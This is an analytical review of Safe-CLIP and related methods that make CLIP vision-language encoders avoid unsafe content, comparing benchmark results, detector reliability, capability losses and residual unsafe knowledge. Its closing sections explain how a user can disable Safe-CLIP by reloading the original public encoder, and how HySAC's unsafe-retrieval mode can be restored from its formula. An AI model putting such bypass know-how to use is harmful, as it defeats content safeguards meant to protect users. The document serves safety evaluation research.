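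With Stable Diffusion 2.0, combining Safe-CLIP with Safe Latent Diffusion did worse on I2P than Safe Latent Diffusion alone. The rate rose from 12.4% to 16.6%, with increases in all seven categories, including from 5.6% to 11.8% for sexual prompts. Poppi and colleagues suggest that such strong guidance does not combine well with the altered embeddings. A likely mechanism is that Safe Latent Diffusion steers away from a written list of unsafe concepts, which the text encoder also embeds. If Safe-CLIP moves that list towards safe content, the generator no longer has a clear direction to avoid. This would explain why adding the guidance to Safe-CLIP lowered the rate by only 0.6 points. But the guidance still worked well with Safe-CLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

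Poppi and colleagues also compared Safe-CLIP with a version of ESD trained to erase nudity from the generator. The two were close on I2P's sexual prompts, at 15.9% for Safe-CLIP and 17.7% for ESD. Safe-CLIP's lead was larger on ViSU's sexual prompts, at 4.1% compared with 8.6% for ESD, but those prompts resemble Safe-CLIP's training data.

Yousaf and colleagues found lower rates on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their retrained Safe-CLIP reduced the rate from 37.1% to 16.1%, and SafeR-CLIP reduced it to 16.0%, so SafeR-CLIP's gentler training did not make it less safe on this test. Fine-tuning on safe data alone only reduced the rate to 34.4%, which shows that most of the reduction came from redirection. However, negative prompts achieved 12.3% without any training. They had done slightly worse than Safe-CLIP in the original paper, so the ranking of methods depends on the test.

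### How reliable the detectors are

NudeNet and Q16 make many mistakes. For the HySAC paper, Poppi ran both on 1,000 nude images from NudeNet's own data. NudeNet missed 8.8% and Q16 missed 71.5%. Q16 was designed for a broader range of content, so nudity is an unfavourable test for it, but the result shows why the two have to be used together. Even the combination can fail on content that neither handles well. For example, *UnsafeBench*'s reviewers found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can analyse images, had classified as safe.

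*UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, reports that NudeNet recognises unsafe content less well in AI-generated images than in the real photographs in its training data. The true rates of unsafe images could therefore be higher than those in the table. Comparisons between methods are still valid if the detectors miss the same share of each method's unsafe images, but nobody has checked this for Safe-CLIP.

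Q16 is also built on CLIP, like the model under test. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes it as comparing an image's CLIP embedding with fixed embeddings that represent safe and unsafe content. Q16 classifies the finished image, while Safe-CLIP's text encoder processes the prompt, so the test is not circular. But if CLIP's image encoder doesn't capture something unsafe in an image, Q16 will probably miss it too.

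Detector settings also vary between papers. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) used different versions of NudeNet for different benchmarks, and confidence thresholds of 0.45 or 0.6, to match earlier papers. Poppi used a threshold of 0.7 in the HySAC comparison. A higher threshold flags fewer images, so rates are hard to compare across papers.

Neither detector measures image quality. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that both often classify meaningless noise as safe, so a method can improve its score by ruining the image. They used a vision-language model to sort images into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and not relevant. In a stress test on sexual prompts, they removed an internal limit from Safe Latent Diffusion and raised its strength far above normal. At the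 most extreme setting, 85% of images from its strongest variant were not relevant, which for these prompts means they showed no human figure.

No one has applied this four-way check to Safe-CLIP. Poppi and colleagues measured image quality only on ordinary captions, so we can't tell from the 3.6% on ViSU prompts how many of the remaining images showed a sensible safe version of the scene.

### Captioning

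To test the effect of the image encoder, Poppi and colleagues had LLaVA describe the real unsafe photographs from the search test before and after they changed its encoder. They used GPT-3.5 to classify each description as NSFW or not. The table gives the percentage of NSFW descriptions with each encoder.

| Model | NudeNet images | NSFW URLs | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (13B) | 62.6 → 26.7 | 46.8 → 19.4 | 22.2 → 11.7 |
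| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 69.2 → 15.1 | 45.3 → 9.1 | 23.3 → 7.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (13B) | 65.8 → 12.3 | 41.5 → 8.3 | 19.5 → 4.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 (13B) | 66.4 → 10.0 | 46.4 → 6.8 | 24.6 → 11.7 |

These reductions are large, and Yousaf and colleagues found the same pattern with a different language model as judge. On NudeNet images, the share of NSFW captions fell from 75.5% to 31.5% with Safe-CLIP and to 25.4% with SafeR-CLIP.

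Some of the improvement does not come from redirection. On SMID, fine-tuning on safe data alone reduced the share of NSFW captions from 24.2% to 17.0%, nearly half of Safe-CLIP's drop. On NudeNet images, it accounted for only about a fifth of the drop. Training on COCO's everyday scenes may make the encoder more likely to represent images as everyday scenes.

A clean caption can also mislead. In one of Yousaf and colleagues' examples, LLaVA with the original encoder described a man posing by a car as exposing himself. With SafeR-CLIP, it described him as enjoying "a casual and relaxed moment". Redirection gives the user a different picture in search, but in captioning it changes only the description. That may suit an application that must never produce explicit text, but it would be harmful in one that uses captions to detect explicit images or to warn people who cannot see them.

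### What the encoders lose

Safe-CLIP slightly reduces the quality of images generated from harmless prompts. Poppi and colleagues generated 30,000 images from COCO captions and measured their Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for a closer match. It rose from 14.7 to 15.7 with Safe-CLIP and to 19.2 with the strong version of Safe Latent Diffusion. On LAION captions, it rose from 20.1 to 21.9 and 28.9, respectively. Safe Latent Diffusion does better on I2P but loses more quality on harmless prompts.

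The scores of LLaVA 1.5 (7B) fell more. Its perception score on MME, a broad test of multimodal models, fell 16%, from 1,513 to 1,268. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 50.4% on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, and from 87.0% to 82.8% on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there. Poppi and colleagues call this partial degradation, which is fair for most of the benchmarks but understates the drop on MME.

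The most serious loss was in zero-shot classification accuracy, which the original paper did not measure. On the eleven datasets Yousaf and colleagues used, average accuracy fell from 74.3% with CLIP to 52.2% with the retrained Safe-CLIP. Fine-tuning on safe data alone accounts for about 7 of the 22 lost points, and adding redirection accounts for the other 15. SafeR-CLIP roughly halves the loss from redirection but does not reduce the loss from fine-tuning on safe data.

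The loss is greatest where the classes are hard to tell apart. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 60.5% with safe data alone and to 43.6% with Safe-CLIP. In the HySAC paper, Poppi found much less damage on five datasets, only one of which was among Yousaf and colleagues' eleven. Safe-CLIP lost 6.7 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and about two points on each of two sets of common objects. It gained on the other two, where CLIP had scored only about 20%, and its average over all five was almost unchanged.

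Both findings can be right. COCO's captions describe everyday objects in general terms, so fine-tuning on them does little to preserve the encoder's ability to tell two species of flower apart. In Poppi's search tests on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, the correct image was among the first five results for 89.9% of captions, up from 87.3% with CLIP. Switching to Safe-CLIP might do little harm to an ordinary photo library but could make a tool for identifying plants or car models much less useful. The comparison is imperfect, because Yousaf and colleagues tested a retrained model.

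Fine-tuning may also make CLIP less safe on safe inputs, which none of these tests would detect. D’Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2025) report this effect for training-based safety methods in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*. The searches above pair safe queries only with safe galleries, so they cannot show whether a harmless query has become more likely to return something unsafe.

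### Newer encoders and generators

The systems in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024. Yousaf and colleagues went furthest beyond the original CLIP by applying both methods to SigLIP, a similar Google model trained with a different loss. Safe-CLIP's method lowered average zero-shot accuracy from 83.8% to 71.3% and raised R@1 for unsafe captions on NSFWCaps from 18.1 to 46.7. SafeR-CLIP's method lowered accuracy less, to 76.6%, and raised R@1 more, to 72.1. The trade-off is therefore not limited to CLIP, and SafeR-CLIP's method also works better than Safe-CLIP's on SigLIP.

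Using the SafeR-CLIP version of SigLIP in LLaVA-OneVision, a 2024 successor to LLaVA, reduced the rate of unsafe output on NudeNet images from 19.6% to 9.4%. It also lowered accuracy on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, from 81.8% to 78.0%, and the score on POPE from 89.1 to 87.7.

Some newer image generators rely less on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, two open models from 2024, combine CLIP text encoders with T5, an encoder trained only on text. A safer CLIP would not change how T5 encodes the prompt. Qwen-Image, from 2025, uses a vision-language model instead of CLIP, so it has no CLIP encoder to replace. Neither Poppi and colleagues nor Yousaf and colleagues tested a generator of either kind.

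The newer models still need safeguards. Kil and colleagues tested them on I2P, using the 60 prompts in each category that ranked highest by Q16. Without safeguards, 44.5% of Stable Diffusion 3's images and 36.4% of FLUX.1-dev's were fully unsafe.

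## Whether the unsafe concepts are removed

The phrase "Removing NSFW Concepts" in the Safe-CLIP paper's title could mean several things. The model may return or help to produce unsafe content less often. Its embeddings may no longer carry the unsafe part of an input (invariance). Or its weights may no longer contain knowledge of unsafe things. Poppi and colleagues use language that fits each meaning. They aim for an embedding space that is "invariant with respect to inappropriate inputs" and speak of "unlearning", but conclude that the model is "less sensitive to NSFW concepts".

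The tests in search, image generation and captioning support the claim about behaviour, at least for unsafe inputs. By the measures below, Safe-CLIP gets roughly halfway to invariance, and there is little evidence that fine-tuning removed the knowledge of unsafe concepts from its weights.

### Unsafe captions still find unsafe images

The ViSU search test can be used to check invariance because its gallery mixes 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe images. The Safe-CLIP paper gives only the percentage of captions whose safe counterpart ranks first. In the HySAC paper, Poppi also reports how often the matching unsafe image ranks first. The last column of the table is calculated as explained below and does not come from either paper.

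| Query | Top result | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Perfect redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption | Its safe image | 2.0 | 8.0 | 23 |
| Unsafe caption | Its unsafe image | 68.4 | 47.7 | 23 |
| Unsafe image | Its safe caption | 4.6 | 19.1 | 23 |
| Unsafe image | Its unsafe caption | 67.1 | 32.1 | 23 |

If redirection worked perfectly, each unsafe image and caption would have the same embedding as its safe counterpart. Safe captions retrieve the right photograph from a gallery of 5,000 in 45.9% of searches. If the gallery also included the 5,000 unsafe counterparts, an unsafe caption would match the right photograph and its unsafe counterpart equally well in those 45.9% of searches, so each would come first in about 23%. The same reasoning gives 23% for image queries.

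Safe-CLIP ranks an unsafe caption's own unsafe image first six times as often as the safe one, compared with 34 times as often for CLIP. Fine-tuning made a large difference, but the embeddings must still contain something that links the unsafe caption to the unsafe image. For image queries, Safe-CLIP's ratio is 1.7 to 1.

This inference depends partly on which encoder embedded the gallery, which Poppi and colleagues do not say. It was probably Safe-CLIP's own, because D'Incà and colleagues used one model for both queries and gallery and got 7.9% and 20.3% for the safe counterparts, almost the same as the 8.0% and 19.1% first reported. If the original CLIP had embedded the gallery, the embeddings of safe and unsafe images would have stayed separate, and a perfectly redirected caption would usually have been closer to the safe image. Safe-CLIP's 8.0% would then be even further from the ideal.

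The quality of the pairs is a more serious problem. In the pair where the unsafe image shows a gun beside a child and the safe one shows a cake beside fruit, an encoder could ignore the gun and still find the unsafe image because of the child. On NSFWCaps, where the two captions match more closely, Yousaf and colleagues' retrained Safe-CLIP ranked the safe image first for 35.4% of unsafe captions. Perfect redirection would give about 38%, half of the model's score with safe captions. They don't report how often the unsafe image came first, so this doesn't prove invariance, but mismatched scenes probably explain part of the imbalance on ViSU.

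By the same calculation, a perfectly invariant model would score only 23% on ViSU. A model can do better only by keeping safe and unsafe images apart and favouring the safe ones. Safe-CLIP's losses pull both images in a quadruplet towards the same place, so they don't train it to do this. SafeR-CLIP's loss pushes an unsafe caption away from its unsafe image. Its score of 79.5% on NSFWCaps is nearly twice what an invariant model could reach, so SafeR-CLIP must still distinguish safe images from unsafe ones.

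### A side effect on harmless queries

R@1 mixes safety with accuracy. A model that retrieves the wrong safe image for an unsafe caption scores zero, although the user sees nothing unsafe. D'Incà and colleagues therefore developed the SafeGround measures. For each caption in a quadruplet, they check whether the model gives the safe or the unsafe image a higher similarity score. They do the same for each image with the two captions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the safe option scores higher.

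| Query | CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 73.1 | 50.1 |
| Unsafe caption | 5.2 | 19.0 |
| Safe image | 87.4 | 81.5 |
| Unsafe image | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| All four queries in a quadruplet | 1.2 | 6.4 |

These figures provide another check on invariance, one that does not depend on how the model embeds the gallery. The safe and unsafe captions in a quadruplet are compared with the same two images, so if the text encoder gave both captions the same embedding, they would be closer to the safe image equally often. The rates differ by 68 points with CLIP and 31 with Safe-CLIP, so fine-tuning removed a little over half of the gap. For image queries, the gap fell by about two fifths, from 80 points to 47.

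In the first row, CLIP matched a safe caption to the safe image almost three times out of four, but Safe-CLIP did no better than chance. D'Incà and colleagues suggest that the model forgot useful knowledge during fine-tuning, but redirection is a simpler explanation. If the image encoder represents the safe and unsafe images alike, a safe caption fits both equally well, so perfect redirection would produce a score of 50%.

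This is a weakness for a search engine. Someone looking for a picture of people in a park could get a violent version of the scene because the encoder represents it as harmless. The test exaggerates the risk because it always includes an unsafe version of the exact scene in the caption, which few real collections would. A possible remedy is to embed the collection with the original image encoder and use Safe-CLIP only for text queries, as the 2023 version of the method did.

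### HySAC keeps unsafe content recognisable

Three of the five researchers behind HySAC had worked on Safe-CLIP, but the new model takes the opposite approach and gives unsafe content its own region. Poppi argues that ignoring unsafe content hides a model's flaws, while a model that recognises it lets users decide whether to see it.

It does this in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, which branch from general ideas to specific ones. HySAC treats an unsafe scene as a special case of the safe scene. Within each quadruplet, training puts the safe caption closest to the centre, followed by the safe image, the unsafe caption and the unsafe image.

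To enforce this order, each item gets a cone that opens away from the centre and is narrower the further out the item lies. The more specific item should lie inside the cone of the more general one. For a general item $q$ and a specific item $p$, the loss is

$$L(p,q)=\max\big(0,\ \phi(p,q)-\eta\,\omega(q)\big)$$

where $\phi$ measures how far $p$ lies from the axis of the cone, as an angle, and $\omega$ is half the cone's opening angle. The constant $\eta$ adjusts the width and is 1 in the final model. The loss is zero anywhere inside the cone. Contrastive losses also match captions with images in all four combinations of safe and unsafe.

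HySAC moves a search query straight towards the centre until it reaches a boundary for safe content, calculated from the average distance of safe content in the data. The query's direction, which represents the scene, stays the same. A moderator looking for unsafe material can use a boundary further out.

HySAC ranks the safe counterpart first for 30.5% of unsafe captions and 42.1% of unsafe images. With the boundary set for unsafe content, it ranks the matching unsafe image first for 81.1% of unsafe captions, more than the original CLIP. It also returned safe results more often than Safe-CLIP in five of six searches with real unsafe photographs. The exception was caption queries with SMID, where HySAC returned safe results 80.1% of the time and Safe-CLIP 83.4%.

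The comparison on ViSU favours HySAC, because its search is directed towards safe content, while Safe-CLIP receives only the query. One could give the original CLIP similar help by running a classifier over the gallery and deleting whatever it flags. Hyperbolic space alone does not explain HySAC's gain. A model that Poppi trained in hyperbolic space with Safe-CLIP's losses found the safe image for only 5.1% of unsafe captions. With HySAC's own losses in ordinary flat space, the figure was 2.1%.

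HySAC can also classify an image as unsafe if its distance from the centre exceeds a threshold, but the results depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.52, the model detected 99.5% of 1,000 nude images, with a false-positive rate of 43.7% on a separate set of safe and unsafe pictures. At 0.53, the false-positive rate fell to 16.5%, but the model detected only 89.2% of the nude images. The paper's main comparison with other classifiers combines the 99.5% detection rate with the 16.5% false-positive rate, which no single threshold achieves.

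The main objection to HySAC is that its embeddings, unlike Safe-CLIP's, do not have the geometry that Stable Diffusion learned to use. Poppi acknowledges that the part of Stable Diffusion that produces the image would have to be adapted to them. For this reason, Yousaf and colleagues call hyperbolic methods "currently incompatible with downstream applications".

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by placing HySAC's text encoder in front of the generator. Its detector learns the radius around the centre that encloses most safe prompts, and treats any prompt outside it as harmful. A second component finds the words responsible and removes or replaces them, so the generator receives ordinary text. The detector's precision and recall on ViSU were both 0.98, although HySAC had learned from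 the same kind of captions.

Keeping unsafe content recognisable also makes misuse easier. Poppi planned to release HySAC without the option to move queries towards unsafe content, but the paper gives the formula, so a programmer could restore it. Researchers have not settled on either approach. The later *ShieldCLIP* (2026) returns to Safe-CLIP's goal of redirecting unsafe content.

### How close safe and unsafe prompts lie

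Maljkovic and colleagues also compared how well CLIP, Safe-CLIP and HySAC separate safe prompts from harmful ones, using 23,172 prompts, most of them from ViSU. They measured purity, which is the average share of a prompt's five nearest neighbours that have the same label as the prompt, safe or harmful. They also measured the silhouette score, which ranges from -1 to 1 and is high when the two groups form compact, well-separated clusters.

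| Measure | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity of five nearest neighbours | 0.778 | 0.597 | 0.913 |
| Silhouette score | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.082 |

On both measures, the models rank as expected from their training, since HySAC pulls safe and harmful prompts apart while Safe-CLIP brings them together. But even HySAC's silhouette score is close to zero, so the two groups are far from forming compact clusters.

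Perfect redirection would give a purity of about 0.4, because every harmful prompt would share its position with its safe counterpart. Its five nearest neighbours would then be that counterpart and two complete pairs, so only two of the five would have its label. Safe-CLIP's 0.597 is about halfway between this value and CLIP's 0.778, which is close to the estimate from SafeGround. Purity may also understate what remains, because a trained classifier can use differences that do not affect which prompts are neighbours.

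Low separability is a sign of success for Safe-CLIP, but it means that a developer who wants to detect unsafe prompts from their embeddings should use CLIP or HySAC instead.

### What remains in the weights

The way Safe-CLIP was trained already makes complete removal from the weights unlikely. Because $A$ has only 16 rows, the correction $BA$ to a weight matrix $W$ has no effect in most directions. If $W$ is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, there is a space of at least 984 dimensions in which $Ax=0$ for every input $x$. For those inputs,

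$$(W+BA)x = Wx$$

so the layer does exactly what it did before. The correction can still have a large effect if unsafe inputs differ from safe ones mainly in the remaining 16 dimensions. But it is better described as a narrow detour added to the original model than as a deletion.

Maljkovic and colleagues found that CLIP and Safe-CLIP also have very similar internal representations. They used a measure of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, where 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and scale. CLIP and Safe-CLIP scored 0.977, compared with 0.907 for CLIP and HySAC. This supports the view that Safe-CLIP's correction is limited, but it is only weak evidence about unsafe concepts in particular, because such a broad measure can miss a small change that matters for safety.

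D’Incà and colleagues worked on the weights more directly. Their method, Unsafe Weights Manipulation, makes CLIP safer without training it. They pass 400 quadruplets for each of the twenty unsafe categories through the encoders and estimate how much each weight contributes to processing safe and unsafe inputs. The estimate combines the size of the weight with the strength of the signals that reach it. They then score weight $ij$ in a layer by the ratio

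$$\Phi_{ij}=\frac{\Phi_{ij}^{\text{unsafe}}}{\Phi_{ij}^{\text{safe}}}$$

A high ratio means a weight matters more for unsafe content. In the text encoder, they also multiply the ratio by the size of the weight. In each layer they modify, they reverse the signs of the highest-scoring weights that together account for 2% of the total score.

With this change, CLIP scored the safe image higher for 11.7% of unsafe captions, up from 5.2%, and the safe caption higher for 20.5% of unsafe images, up from 7.6%. These gains are about half as large as Safe-CLIP's, but the modified CLIP still scored the safe image higher for 71.2% of safe captions. Its average zero-shot accuracy on 17 datasets fell from 72.7% to 61.3%.

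Safe-CLIP's accuracy on the same datasets was 54.2%. D'Incà and colleagues appear to have tested the released model, since its results on safe captions and images exactly match those in the original paper. The large loss of general ability that Yousaf and colleagues found was therefore not caused only by their retraining. Accuracy fell most on satellite images, from 60.6% to 27.6%.

The most relevant test of whether the concepts were removed applied the method to Safe-CLIP itself. The share of unsafe images matched to the safe caption rose from 34.2% to 42.2%, although unsafe captions did slightly worse. When LLaVA used Safe-CLIP's image encoder to describe unsafe ViSU images, the share of NSFW descriptions fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Safe-CLIP must therefore still contain weights that handle unsafe content differently from safe content, and changing them affects the model's behavior.

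This does not mean that unsafe knowledge sits in a few identifiable weights. The drop in zero-shot accuracy shows that the selected weights also serve other purposes, and D’Incà and colleagues acknowledge that a single weight may hold overlapping knowledge. A stronger test would be to retrain Safe-CLIP briefly on unsafe pairs and see whether it picks up unsafe concepts faster than a model that never learned them. Neither D’Incà and colleagues nor Poppi and colleagues tried this.

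*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that image generators trained to forget harmful content still retain hidden representations of it. This is another reason for caution about whether Safe-CLIP removes unsafe concepts.

### Whether Safe-CLIP can be switched off

Poppi and colleagues claim that Safe-CLIP is harder to disable than filters that check finished images or methods that steer the generator. A user who runs an image generator can disable either of those by editing its code. Safe-CLIP's changes are part of the weights, so the group argues that editing the code cannot deactivate them. They also merge the correction $BA$ into $W$ before release, so that someone who receives the model has no easy access to the original weights.

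The argument fails for the models the group has released, because the original encoders are public. In Poppi and colleagues' instructions, a program loads Safe-CLIP by name through the standard software for CLIP. Because the two models are compatible, a user can restore the original CLIP by changing that name and leaving the rest of the program the same.

Users of a hosted service can neither replace the encoder nor turn off an output filter. The argument is strongest for a developer who trains a new CLIP-like model and publishes only the fine-tuned version. Poppi and colleagues recommend using their method this way, as a last step before a model's release. Even then, users could retrain the published weights, and nobody has measured how much effort that would take.

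As part of the same plan, the Safe-CLIP paper advises against removing all unsafe content from the original training data. This makes the method a way to control how a model uses what it has learned, which doesn't fit well with the word "removing" in the paper's title.

The group also states that Safe-CLIP is not guaranteed to work. They show examples in which Stable Diffusion still produced unsafe images with the new text encoder, and suggest a larger and more varied training set as a remedy. Poppi likewise warns that HySAC may fail to direct a query to safe content.
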